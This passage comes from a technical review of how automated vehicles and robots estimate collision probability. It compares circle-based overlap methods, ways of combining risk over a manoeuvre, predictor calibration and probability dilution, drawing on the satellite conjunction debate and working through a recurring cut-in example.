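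Its median error was 3.5%, which appears to mean 3.5 percentage points, since the method was tuned on the absolute difference between probabilities. That is accurate enough to recognise a 0.2 risk but not to apply a threshold of 0.01. A grid also covers only a limited range. If it ended at three standard deviations, the car that keeps its lane in the cut-in case would have an overlap probability of exactly zero.

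### Circles

Circles are convenient because two of them overlap whenever their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, whichever way the cars point. The simplest method draws one circle around each car. In the cut-in case, each circle needs a radius of 2.46 m, so any two centres within 4.92 m of each other count as an overlap. A car that keeps its lane, 3.5 m to the side, then has an overlap probability of 0.998 instead of 0.0013.

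Several smaller circles in a row fit a car much better. The smallest radius with which $N_c$ evenly spaced circles cover a car of length $l$ and width $w$ is

$$r = \sqrt{\left(\frac{l}{2N_c}\right)^2 + \frac{w^2}{4}}$$

*Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* covers both cars with circles. For each position of the other car on a grid, the software finds the range of headings at which each pair of circles would touch. It merges the ranges so no heading counts twice, looks up their total probability, and then adds up the results over the grid. The ranges depend only on the sizes of the cars, so the software can compute them in advance.

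The paper proves that this estimate is never below the true overlap probability, because the circles cover everything the rectangles do. The proof applies to the exact integral, but the timing tests approximated it on a grid of 20 by 20 positions in distance and direction. At 3.5 m from the ego vehicle, grid points in neighbouring directions are more than 1 m apart. If the position error were 0.2 m, most of the probability could fall between two grid points, and the computed value could be too low. A finer grid would fix this but take longer to compute.

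In the paper's three test scenarios, using more than three circles per car made no significant difference, but it matters more in the cut-in case. For a car that keeps its lane, the estimated probability of overlap is 0.16 with two circles, 0.023 with three and 0.008 with four. The three-circle estimate is only 2 percentage points too high, which hardly changes the weighted total of 0.20, but it overstates the risk of an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre by a factor of 17. With a threshold of 0.01, this error would prevent the ego vehicle from passing.

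### One circle that moves

In *MoCCA*, Kern and Birkner (2026) tried to get most of this accuracy from a single circle per car. The circle has a radius of $w/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41 m for a car 2.0 m wide, and can slide along the car's centreline. The software finds the points where the two centrelines come closest, places the circles there, and computes the probability that they overlap. It converts the heading error into extra position error, because turning a car moves any circle that isn't at the car's centre.

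Because each circle covers only part of its car, the method can underestimate the probability of overlap. If the other car is turned further than expected, an uncovered corner may hit the ego vehicle even though the circles do not overlap.

Kern and Birkner tested the method on six cases with cars 5 m long and 2.2 m wide. In three, the cars met head-on with full overlap, met with half overlap, or passed with a gap of 1.1 m. The other three were crossings, including a near-miss at the same distance. The position errors were 0.5 m in each direction and the heading error 0.5 rad (29 degrees). Kern and Birkner used random sampling with 10,000 samples as the reference, and also ran a single enclosing circle and the multi-circle method from *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations* (Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues, 2024).

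They report a maximum underestimate of 49.6 percentage points, so a true probability of 0.6 could in principle come out as 0.1. This maximum is for the two near-misses, where the moving circles were 0.19 m apart. Their formula for the worst possible error gives the same number for that distance and heading error, so the figure seems to be an upper bound, not a measured error.

To limit the error, they add a safety distance to the sum of the two radii, $r_c$:

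$$d_s = r_c\left(\frac{1}{\cos(n\sigma_\theta)} - 1\right)$$

With $n = 3$, the underestimate can't exceed 0.3%. For the test cars, this requires a correction of 0.15 m at a heading error of 0.1 rad and 0.66 m at 0.2 rad. At the 0.5 rad of the main tests, it requires 41 m, which would flag every car on the road as a collision. The correction is therefore useful only when the heading is well known.

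When the heading is well known, though, the method overestimates even without the added distance. With heading errors below 0.1 rad, it gave a probability of 0.325 in the near-miss where random sampling gave 0.023. The estimate also jumps when the two cars are parallel, because the closest points switch suddenly from one end of the cars to the other as the cars draw level. Kern and Birkner list this as a limitation, and it matters because cars in neighbouring lanes are nearly always parallel.

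The table shows the methods' results for the cut-in case when the cars are level with each other, the sideways error is 0.5 m and the headings are known. The times are the averages that Kern and Birkner measured for computing the probability at one instant.

| Method | Overlap probability if the car keeps its lane | Weighted over both manoeuvres | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, 10,000 samples | 0.0013 ± 0.0004 | 0.20 | 13.5 ms |
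| One enclosing circle | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.038 ms |
| Three circles | 0.023 | 0.22 | 0.60 ms |
| Moving circle (MoCCA) | 0.090 | 0.27 | 0.045 ms |

Checking a single plan against twenty road users with six manoeuvres each, at 50 instants, requires 6,000 overlap probabilities. At these speeds, computing them takes 81 s with random sampling, 3.6 s with three circles and 0.27 s with the moving circle. The measurements come from code run through Python, and a real system would first discard road users that are too far away to matter. Even so, Philipp and Goehring's octagon needed only about 0.009 ms per instant, though on a different computer, and it uses the true outlines, so it looks like the better choice for cars on a straight road.

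### When an overestimate is safe

Engineers usually prefer methods that may overestimate the probability of overlap but never underestimate it. This is sensible if the ego vehicle responds to a high estimate with a harmless action, such as slowing down on an empty road. Estimating 0.22 when the true probability is 0.20 also does no harm if the vehicle would brake at either value.

Overestimating the probability becomes a problem when the vehicle has to choose between risky options, because the methods do not overestimate all of them equally. A single circle around one of Kern and Birkner's test cars extends 0.23 m beyond the bumpers but 1.63 m beyond the sides. The single-circle method matched the reference better than any other circle method in the head-on test with full overlap, but it gave a collision probability of 1 in the near-miss with a 1.1 m gap.

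Suppose a lorry ahead stops suddenly, and braking would leave a 0.3 probability of hitting it. The ego vehicle could instead steer into the next lane and pass another car with 1.5 m to spare, at a true risk of 0.0013. With the single circle, the estimated risk of steering is 0.998 and the estimated risk of braking hardly changes, so a planner that relied on these estimates would brake, even though braking is over 200 times more likely to cause a collision.

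Required safety margins can also leave a planner with no options. Xu and colleagues compared their pipeline with a planner that had to keep the collision probability at every instant below 1%. In 14.2% of its cycles, this planner found no permitted path and repeated its last workable command. It collided in 10 of 100 trials, mainly because the clearance it required had grown wider than the lane. Growing covariance caused this increase, but an oversized circle used as a vehicle's outline takes up road space in the same way.

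Sudha, Hatledal and Coates (2026), in *ColNav*, enlarge each predicted outline by a chosen number of standard deviations and test whether the enlarged shapes intersect, instead of computing a probability. If the shapes intersect, the method also estimates the time to collision. In the cut-in case, the chosen number determines the outcome. At two standard deviations, the enlarged outline of a car that keeps its lane leaves 0.5 m free, and the ego vehicle may pass. At four, the outline reaches 0.5 m into the ego vehicle's path, so the ego vehicle has to stay behind a car that would almost certainly have kept its lane.

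## Computing the probability of a collision over a whole manoeuvre

A planner needs one collision probability for each plan, but the methods in the previous section give an overlap probability for each instant. Suppose the software checks a three-second manoeuvre in 30 steps of 0.1 s and finds an overlap probability of 0.02 at every step. The probability of a collision during the manoeuvre could then be anything from 0.02 to 0.60.

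If the same 2% of possible futures overlap at every step, the answer is 0.02. If a different 2% overlap each time, the steps add up to 0.60. If the steps are independent, like 30 separate throws of a die, the answer is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{k}(1-P_k) = 1 - 0.98^{30} = 0.45$$

The table shows what happens when the software checks the same manoeuvre every 0.05 s instead.

| Assumption | 30 steps | 60 steps |
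|---|---|---|
| The same futures overlap at every step | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The steps are independent | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| No future overlaps at more than one step (the plain sum) | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The collision probability calculated by assuming independent steps has risen to 0.70, and the sum of the step probabilities now exceeds 1, even though nothing on the road has changed. As the steps get finer, the figure that assumes independence approaches 1 for this manoeuvre, however small the risk at each step.

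Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi give physical examples of these assumptions in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*. Independence suits a robot driving under falling rocks, since a new rock can fall at any moment, while full dependence suits a robot passing a pillar whose position is fixed but not exactly known. In their simulation of a round robot passing a round obstacle, assuming independence over 10,000 steps gave collision probabilities close to 1 even for very small objects.

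Errors in another car's predicted position are strongly correlated between nearby time steps. With the gap and speed errors used so far in the cut-in case (0.5 m and 1 m/s), the correlation between the position errors at 3.4 s and 3.5 s is 0.9999. Without these errors, the outlines overlap with probability 0.2 at each moment of a 0.9 s period. Treating nine steps in that period as independent gives a collision probability of 0.87, and using 18 steps gives 0.98, but the correct figure is 0.20.

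Taking the highest probability at any step, as Jansson and Gustafsson's Volvo did, avoids this inflation but can give too low a figure. With the same errors in gap and speed, the overlap probability in the cut-in case peaks at 0.16, while the correct figure is 0.20. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* limits the probability at each instant, as do Calliess, Osborne and Roberts (2018) in *Conservative collision prediction and avoidance for stochastic trajectories*. This has the same weakness, since a limit of 0.02 at each of 30 steps would still allow a collision probability of up to 0.60 over the manoeuvre.

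Steps that are too far apart cause a different error. If a car crosses the ego vehicle's path at right angles, the outlines overlap for at most 0.33 s at 20 m/s, so a check every 0.5 s can miss the collision. For this reason, *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) warns that neither the sum nor the independent formula is guaranteed to be too high or too low. In tests by Paiola and colleagues, the sum with 25 steps was too low for a path straight through the obstacle's expected position, but with many more steps it predicted a collision even on the safest paths.

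### Sampling whole paths

The reference method estimates the probability of a collision during a manoeuvre by simulating many possible futures. For each sample, the software draws a manoeuvre for the other car, along with errors in its starting state and later acceleration, and moves both cars through the entire horizon. If their outlines touch at any time, the sample counts as one collision, however long they overlap. The share of samples with a collision is the estimate of the manoeuvre collision probability. *Fast Collision Probability Estimation Based on Finite-Dimensional Monte Carlo Method* (2020) proves that this share converges to the true probability for a continuous path. The computing time grows with the number of samples multiplied by the number of time steps.

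Rare collisions again need many samples. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws dangerous paths more often than they really occur and then corrects for this. If $p$ is the true probability density of a path $X_i$ and $q$ the density used for drawing it, the estimate is

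$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,X_i\ \text{collides}} \frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}$$

In the cut-in case, a car that keeps its lane poses a collision risk of 0.0013. Estimating this risk with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 74,000 ordinary samples. If the software shifts the bell curve for the sideways error three standard deviations towards the ego vehicle, half the samples are collisions, and about 340 samples are enough for the same accuracy.

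That works because it is obvious where the danger lies. Janson and colleagues note that there is no general way to choose $q$. If a collision can happen in two ways, such as a late cut-in or sudden braking, samples concentrated on the cut-in may include hardly any braking cases and miss most of the probability of a braking collision.

Sampling whole paths gives the right answer only if the sampled errors also persist from one step to the next as they would on the road. Gaussian mixtures usually leave out this persistence, and drawing a new error at every step would make the sampled car jump from side to side, which brings back the independence problem. With errors drawn this way, the car that keeps its lane would have a collision probability of 0.012 over nine steps alongside the ego vehicle and 0.11 over 90 steps. A simple remedy is to draw one error per path and scale it by the standard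 deviation at each step. This assumes that the errors are fully dependent across steps, which is not exactly right but is much closer to how a car moves.

### Counting entries instead of overlaps

Sampling is often too slow for a planner that compares many plans. Altendorfer and Wilkmann avoid sampling by computing how often possible paths enter the ego vehicle's outline. A path usually enters the outline only once, even though it can overlap it at many successive instants.

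Treat the other car as a point and enlarge the ego vehicle's outline to make up for it, as in the previous section. During a very short time $dt$, a point moving towards the front edge at speed $v$ enters if it is less than $v\,dt$ away. The probability of this is the probability density at the edge multiplied by $v\,dt$. Adding this up over all inward speeds and over the width of the edge, then dividing by $dt$, gives

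$$\mu_{\text{front}}(t) = \int_{y_L}^{y_R}\int_0^\infty v\;p_t(x_0, y, v)\;dv\,dy$$

where $x_0$ is the position of the front edge and $y_L$ and $y_R$ are its ends. The other three edges have similar formulas, and the four results add up to the total entry rate $\mu(t)$. Its unit is one over time, because a density per metre multiplied by metres per second gives a probability per second.

The integral of this rate is the expected number of entries. A path that enters once adds one to that number, but a path that enters, leaves and enters again adds two, even though it is only one collision. The expected number can therefore be higher than the collision probability but never lower:

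$$P(\text{collision between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2) \le \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \mu(t)\,dt$$

This assumes that the cars are not already touching at $t_1$.

In the cut-in case, suppose the other car, if it cuts in, finishes moving over before the ego vehicle reaches it. With the same errors in gap and speed, the entry rate after a cut-in peaks at 1.3 per second, just before 3.0 s. Weighted by the 0.2 probability of a cut-in, the peak is 0.27 per second. Integrating this weighted rate gives a collision probability of 0.005 within 2.5 s, 0.10 within 3 s and 0.20 within 5 s. An overlap probability could not give the 3 s figure. The 2.5 s figure matches the 0.5% chance of a TTC below 2.5 s found earlier, since both are the probability of contact before that time.

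Altendorfer and Wilkmann tested the formula against three million simulated paths in each of two situations. In the first, the other car started 10 m straight ahead and approached at about 2 m/s. In the second, it started 10 m ahead and 10 m to the right. The simulated cars changed their acceleration at random. About 64% of the paths collided in the first situation and 74% in the second. The computed rates closely matched the simulated ones throughout.

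The match was close because few paths entered twice. In a further simulation of ten million paths, 4.5 million collided, and only 0.19% of those entered a second time, so the bound was too high by about 0.2% of its value. The method also needs little computing. Altendorfer and Wilkmann reduced the number of instants they had to evaluate from 120 to 12 or 13 by concentrating on the times when the rate was high.

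The bound is looser when paths cross the edge repeatedly. A weaving car might cross the ego vehicle's side edge three times and count as three collisions. The formula also assumes that positions change smoothly. If the prediction model adds new position noise at every time step, a path near the edge crosses it repeatedly, and the expected number of entries grows without limit as the time steps get shorter.

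Representing the other car by its four corners can also cause double counting. Altendorfer and Wilkmann compute a separate entry rate for each corner, which avoids having to enlarge the ego vehicle's outline. However, both rear corners enter in a full rear-end collision, so adding the corner rates would turn the 0.20 of the cut-in case into 0.40.

### A fast formula with a hidden time unit

Weiss and Behl start from the overlap probability instead, in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*. They convert it into a hazard, the rate at which collisions happen among paths that have not yet collided, and integrate that over the manoeuvre:

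$$\lambda(t) = \frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)}, \qquad P_{\text{collision}} = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

The method was tested on 446 overtakes from a Formula One video game, each with a horizon of up to 6 s. The reference probability for each overtake came from 2,000 sampled paths, checked for collisions at 128 points in time. The table shows the average absolute difference from that reference.

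| Method | Average error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and Behl's hazard formula | 0.065 | 1 ms |
| Sum over time with sampled positions | 0.135 | 1.2 ms |
| Independent steps | 0.450 | 0.4 ms |
| Highest overlap probability, with circles for cars | 0.477 | 0.6 ms |
| Whole-path sampling (the reference) | – | 55.2 ms |

The formula takes 1 ms per estimate and is far more accurate than assuming that steps are independent. That assumption gave an error of 0.450, though the figure depends on the number of steps used. When Weiss and Behl replaced their approximate overlap probabilities with sampled ones, the formula's error fell only to 0.058. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from how the formula combines probabilities over time.

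A hazard should be a probability per unit of time, but $P/(1-P)$ has no units. Integrating it over time gives a result in seconds, and an exponent can't have units. In the cut-in case, an overlap probability of 0.2 gives a hazard of 0.25. Over 0.9 s, the integral is 0.225 and the collision probability is 0.20, which happens to be correct. With time in minutes, the same formula would give 0.004, and in milliseconds it would give almost exactly 1.

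Even with time measured in seconds, the formula agrees with the correct answer of 0.20 only by coincidence. If the ego vehicle closed in twice as fast, the overlap would last half as long and the formula would give 0.11. At half the closing speed, with a long enough horizon, it would give 0.36. The answer should stay at 0.20 in both cases, because the other driver still cuts in one time in five and every cut-in leads to a collision.

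The unit is missing because Weiss and Behl assume that the share of paths without a collision is multiplied by $1-P(t)$ in each small step, whatever its length, which again relies on the independence assumption. Dividing the hazard by the step length would fix the unit, but the result would then depend on the number of steps. By leaving out the step length, they in effect assume about one independent chance of a collision per second. That may suit racing overtakes of a certain duration, but anyone applying the method to traffic at a junction or in a car park would have to check this hidden setting again.

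The reference also has a limitation, because Weiss and Behl sampled its paths from the same prediction that they gave the hazard formula. That prediction was centred on the path the other car actually took, with a standard deviation that grew from 0.1 m to 1 m. The test therefore measures how well the formula approximates an integral, but not how accurate the prediction was. If real drivers strayed twice as far from the predicted path, both the formula and the reference would be wrong, and the error in the table would not reflect this.

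### Several road users

The usual way to combine several road users is to multiply their probabilities of not colliding:

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - P_i)$$

Adding up their hazards, as Weiss and Behl suggest, is equivalent. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025), on robots moving among pedestrians, also converts collision probabilities into event rates and combines them into the probability of "surviving" up to each moment. It adds a constant chance that something unforeseen happens at each step, so possible collisions further ahead count for less.

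*CoSel* (2026), which describes a driving system that chooses among candidate plans, uses a similar product but checks each predicted mode over the whole horizon. For road users that are certainly there, the probability that a plan stays free of collisions is

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \prod_i \sum_m w_{im}\,s(i,m)$$

where $w_{im}$ is the probability of mode $m$ for road user $i$, and $s(i,m)$ is 1 if the outlines never overlap and 0 if they do. Each mode counts once, however long an overlap lasts, so the number of steps no longer inflates the result. But the formula treats each mode as one exact path. On the validation data for *CoSel*, even the best mode was off by 2.0 m after 4 s, which is more than the 1.5 m of clear space in the cut-in case.

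All these products assume that the road users move independently, which *CoSel* acknowledges is an approximation. If two cars each have a 0.2 chance of cutting in, the product gives a 0.36 chance that at least one does, but the earlier example of drivers who react to each other showed that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40. When the probabilities are small, the product can greatly overestimate the risk but only slightly underestimate it. For ten road users with a risk of 0.002 each, both the product and the sum give 0.020, but the true figure could be as low as 0.002 if all the collisions happened in the same futures.

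Errors in the ego vehicle's own state correlate its risks of colliding with different drivers, even if those drivers ignore each other. If the ego vehicle brakes less strongly than planned, it may get closer to every car ahead. Whole-path sampling can account for this by drawing one ego error and one joint scene per sample, then counting a single collision if the ego vehicle hits anyone. This method still needs a predictor that produces joint scenes.

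### Predictors whose errors persist

Zhang and Alanwar's hybrid probabilistic zonotopes put the link between time steps into the prediction itself. Within the forecast, a road user's position at step $t$ is

$$x_t = c_t + B_t\,\beta + D_t\,\alpha + S_t\,\nu_t$$

Here $c_t$ is a central position, $\beta$ selects the manoeuvre, $\alpha$ is a drift between fixed limits, and $\nu_t$ is Gaussian noise. The matrices $B_t$, $D_t$ and $S_t$ set how far $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\nu_t$ move the road user. The software draws $\beta$ and $\alpha$ once per path and $\nu_t$ at each step. A sampled car that starts to drift left therefore keeps the same underlying drift, while the noise adds an independent error at each step.

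Zhang and Alanwar compared this zonotope predictor with an ordinary Gaussian mixture on 39,829 recorded vehicle paths. They placed an imaginary stationary obstacle near each path and counted a collision if the vehicle came within 2 m of it. Each predictor drew 500 paths, and a simulated planner braked if the share that hit the obstacle passed a threshold. With thresholds that gave about 10% false alarms, collisions remained in 6.7% of cases with the zonotopes and 9.7% with the mixture. When only a single time step counted, the mixture did better, with collisions in 6.3% of cases compared with 8.0% for the zonotopes. We would expect this pattern if the zonotopes' advantage comes from linking the time steps.

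Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that independent noise makes the mixture underestimate events that involve several steps. But the event in this test is coming too close at one or more steps, and if the probability at each step is held fixed, independent errors make that event more likely than persistent errors do. The results of a second test are more consistent with this effect. With a threshold of 0.10 for both predictors, the mixture missed about as many collisions as the zonotopes (33.3% against 32.5%) but gave twice as many false alarms (13.0% against 6.5%). It also switched between braking and not braking more than twice as often.

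The two predictors also differ in their probabilities at each step, so neither test isolates the effect of persistent errors. Keeping the zonotope forecast but drawing a new drift at every step would isolate that effect better. The results also may not hold for other traffic. On a second driving dataset, with real moving vehicles instead of imaginary obstacles, the zonotopes ranked a dangerous case above a safe one only 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

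### Reachable sets

Reachable sets don't use probabilities, so they avoid the problem of combining them. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds, one of which, the forward reachable set, contains every state that another vehicle could reach given limits on its acceleration and steering. If the ego vehicle's plan never touches the space this set covers, the two vehicles cannot collide as long as the other vehicle stays within those limits. This is true however likely each movement is and however errors at different times are related.

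Using the forward set makes the ego vehicle excessively cautious. In the cut-in case, a car that can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² needs only 1.0 s to close the 1.5 m gap, and the ego vehicle does not draw level with it until 3.0 s. The forward set therefore blocks the ego vehicle's lane, as it would in almost any ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. Engineers usually limit this caution by using a short horizon and recomputing the set often, but a one-second horizon would not include the possible collision.

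A backward reachable set accounts for the ego vehicle's response. It contains every situation in which the other driver could force a collision whatever the ego vehicle did. Suppose the other car cuts in immediately and brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard after half a second. The other car travels 6.3 m and the ego vehicle 35 m, so braking can avoid a collision if the gap is at least 28.8 m. At 30 m, the ego vehicle is still safe, but if it holds its speed, it will enter the set about 0.1 s later.

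The backward set is less cautious than the forward set, but it still assumes that the other driver does the worst possible thing at the worst possible moment. Wang and colleagues therefore use it only as a first check. They compute it in advance and store it as a table for quick lookup on the road. If the current situation is outside the set, the software treats it as safe without computing a probability, which prevents false alarms from an inaccurate predictor. If it is inside, the software assigns probabilities to the states that the other car could reach and adds up the probabilities of those that overlap the ego vehicle. This gives a separate collision probability for each future time step. Combining them into one probability for the whole manoeuvre still requires deciding how the steps depend on each other.

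## When the stated uncertainty is too small or too large

Every collision probability in the previous sections relies on the stated errors of the tracker and predictor being correct. In the cut-in case, a car that keeps its lane has an overlap probability of 0.0013 if its sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the true standard deviation is 1.0 m, the probability is 0.067, about fifty times as high, and the overlap formula would not reveal the mistake.

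A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the regions it states have a 90% probability of containing a road user should do so 90% of the time. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, such a region is an ellipse that reaches 2.15 standard deviations from the predicted position. If a predictor states half the true standard deviations, its 90% ellipses contain the road user only 44% of the time. If it states double the true values, they almost always contain the road user. The normalized estimation error squared, used for trackers, checks the average size of the same position errors relative to the stated uncertainty.

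For mode probabilities, calibration means that of all the manoeuvres a predictor gives a probability of 0.2, one in five happens.

### Scoring stated probabilities

To draw a reliability diagram, engineers sort predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 0.1 to 0.2, and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average stated probability. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

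The Brier score and the log loss instead score every prediction separately:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better for both scores. Statisticians call them proper scoring rules because the expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true probability.

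Suppose 100 cars are in the position of the other car in the cut-in case, and 20 of them cut in.

| Stated probability of a cut-in | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every car | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 for every car | 0.18 | 0.192 | 0.80 |
| 0 for every car | 0.20 | 0.200 | infinite |
| 0.8 for 20 cars that are indicating (16 cut in), 0.05 for the other 80 (4 cut in) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.26 |

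The predictor that uses the indicators is no better calibrated than the one that gives every car 0.2, but it is much more useful. Only the Brier score and log loss reflect this. The two scores differ most on near-certain predictions. A cut-in after a stated probability of zero adds only 1 to the Brier sum but makes the log loss infinite. Log loss's heavy penalty suits collision risk, where wrongly ruling out an event is the worst error, but it also means that a single wrongly labelled recording can dominate the result.

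### How well calibrated current predictors are

Researchers seldom measure whether a predictor's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, note that most leading predictors with Gaussian outputs come without any check of their confidence levels. Zhou and colleagues name calibration as a goal, but they judge it mainly by mean average precision, which depends on how predictions rank by confidence.

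*CoSel* includes direct measurements from 5,962 frames of simulated driving. Its mode probabilities had a calibration error of only about 0.01. To test the collision risk computed from them, the researchers sent 15 imaginary constant-speed paths through each frame and counted how many hit a recorded road user. The calibration error of the risk was much larger, at 0.07 to 0.08. When the software used detections from the vehicle and from roadside sensors, it overestimated medium risks:

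| Predicted risk | Observed frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 |

When the software used only the vehicle's own detections, 7.1% of the paths to which it assigned zero risk led to a collision. With the roadside sensors added, the figure was 2.9%, so most of the missed collisions seem to have involved road users that the vehicle had not detected. The recorded road users could not react to the imaginary paths, so some of these collisions would not have happened in real traffic.

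*CoSel* treats each mode as an exact path and road users as independent, and both simplifications distort the estimated risk even if every mode probability is right. The average error of 0.01 may also make the predictor look better than it is, because modes with predicted probabilities near zero rarely happen and so lower the average.

A calibration error does not show whether probabilities are too high or too low. *V-ECE* (2026) splits it into overconfidence, when the favoured outcome happens less often than stated, and underconfidence, when it happens more often. These terms can be confusing when applied to risk. *CoSel* overestimates the risk at stated collision probabilities of both 0.35 and 0.65, but the first counts as underconfidence because the favoured outcome is "no collision", while the second counts as overconfidence because it is "collision".

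Calibration can also change when conditions do. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a constant-velocity predictor on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The predictor's 90th-percentile error was almost the same in both cities (23.9 m and 23.7 m). But regions sized to contain 90% of the true positions of cars driving straight contained only 66.9% of those of turning cars.

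The result for cities probably does not extend to learned predictors. A constant-velocity model does not use the map and works equally well on either side of the road, but a network trained on Boston traffic may do worse in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, write that prediction accuracy in unfamiliar scenes often collapses without warning, because the predicted paths still look plausible and the stated uncertainty does not rise. A risk calculation that uses this uncertainty would then underestimate the prediction error when it is largest.

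### Probability dilution

It might seem safe to guard against this by stating larger errors. For the lane-keeping car, 3.5 m to the side, the overlap probability when the cars are level is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.5}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\frac{5.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sideways error in metres. The cars overlap if the other car's centre is 1.5 m to 5.5 m closer to the ego vehicle's side than expected. With any larger error, the other car would be past the ego vehicle on the far side.

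At an error of 0.5 m, the overlap probability is 0.0013. It rises to a peak of 0.28 at 3.3 m, then falls to 0.15 at 10 m and 0.05 at 30 m because the bell curve has become so wide that little of it lies over the ego vehicle. Engineers call this effect probability dilution.

Dilution can disable an alarm. With a stated error of 10 m, the overlap probability is only 0.16 even if the measurements place the other car exactly in the ego vehicle's path. If the vehicle brakes when this probability reaches 0.2, then with a stated error above 7.9 m it will not brake, wherever the measurements place the other car.

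Sideways errors that large are rare, but errors in timing can have a similar effect. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s and another car crosses its path at right angles at 10 m/s. They collide only if the other car arrives within a window of about 0.98 s, and its predicted arrival is in the middle of that window. In the earlier examples, 5-second predictions had position errors of 3.2 m if acceleration changes rapidly and 12.8 m if it stays constant. The collision probability over the whole manoeuvre is 0.87 with the smaller error and 0.30 with the larger one.

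If drivers' accelerations vary that much, the collision probability of 0.30 is correct, because most such cars would arrive too early or too late to collide. If the 12.8 m is padding added for safety, it has lowered the estimated probability of a collision that is in fact likely.

### The dispute over satellites

Satellite operators encountered this problem first. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman explain that operators typically move a satellite if its collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000. They compare dilution to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but that information doesn't show that they are far apart.

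In *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), Balch, Martin and Ferson traced dilution to a general property of probabilities that express incomplete knowledge. They proved that any method that assigns such probabilities will give some false statements a probability arbitrarily close to 1, arbitrarily often. For example, suppose a car's centre is exactly 3.5 m to the side. The statement that the centre is more than 1 mm from that point is false, but a tracker with a 0.5 m error always gives it a probability above 0.998.

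Nobody would brake because of that statement, so the theorem matters only when the false statement is one that people care about. "The satellites will miss each other" can be such a statement, because satellites are small compared with the errors in their positions. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the extreme cases tend to involve a non-linear function of several unknowns, and the distance between two satellites is such a function.

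The theorem applies to uncertainty that comes from ignorance, not from real variation. Giving a satellite a random push may prevent a collision, but adding noise to its measured position does not move the satellite.

Defenders of the low figure reply that it is correct given what the operator knows. One commenter on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can still safely predict losing. Collisions between any two given satellites are rare, so poor data should leave the estimate low. Another commenter replies that a 99.9% chance of safety can come from hardly any measurement, and is reassuring only when it comes from a precise one.

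Hejduk and colleagues accept that a diluted probability doesn't prove safety, but they still recommend treating it like any other probability, because manoeuvres carry risks and operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which accounts for about 95% of potential collisions. They also compared how many manoeuvres different rules would require, using about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA satellites. Two days before closest approach, the usual rule required a manoeuvre in 48 of the cases where dilution was a concern. Shrinking the stated error until the probability peaked, then acting on that peak, would raise the number to 95. Requiring the satellite to stay outside a 95% error ellipse would raise it to 364.

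The low figure can lead to missed collisions. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, calculated how often the estimate would exceed the usual threshold one day before a direct hit. The average was 71% for the satellite Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and only 39% for FGRST. They also show that the standard formula treats every possible miss distance and direction as equally likely before any measurement. This uniform prior may be a reasonable statement of belief, but they doubt that it matches how often different misses occur. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) makes the dependence on the prior explicit by calling the result a "credibility of collision".

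A uniform prior is much harder to defend on a road. With a 10 m sideways error, much of the bell curve for the other car's position falls in fields or buildings. If the road has only two lanes, each 3.5 m wide, and the software rules out every position off the road, the overlap probability rises from 0.15 to 0.54 with the same measurement and error. The defenders are right that the answer should depend on prior knowledge, but a car usually has a map to provide some.

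The argument for doing nothing by default is also weaker for cars, because slowing down usually delays a trip by a few seconds and a car's sensors detect most of the road users that could hit it.

### A robot in a crowded corridor

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens tested how driving changes when the stated errors are too small or too large in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026). A simulated robot travelled 36 m along a corridor among pedestrians walking along or across it. The researchers misstated the errors both for the robot's own position (localization) and for the pedestrians' predicted positions. The table shows the results for the densest crowd, with at least 100 runs per setting.

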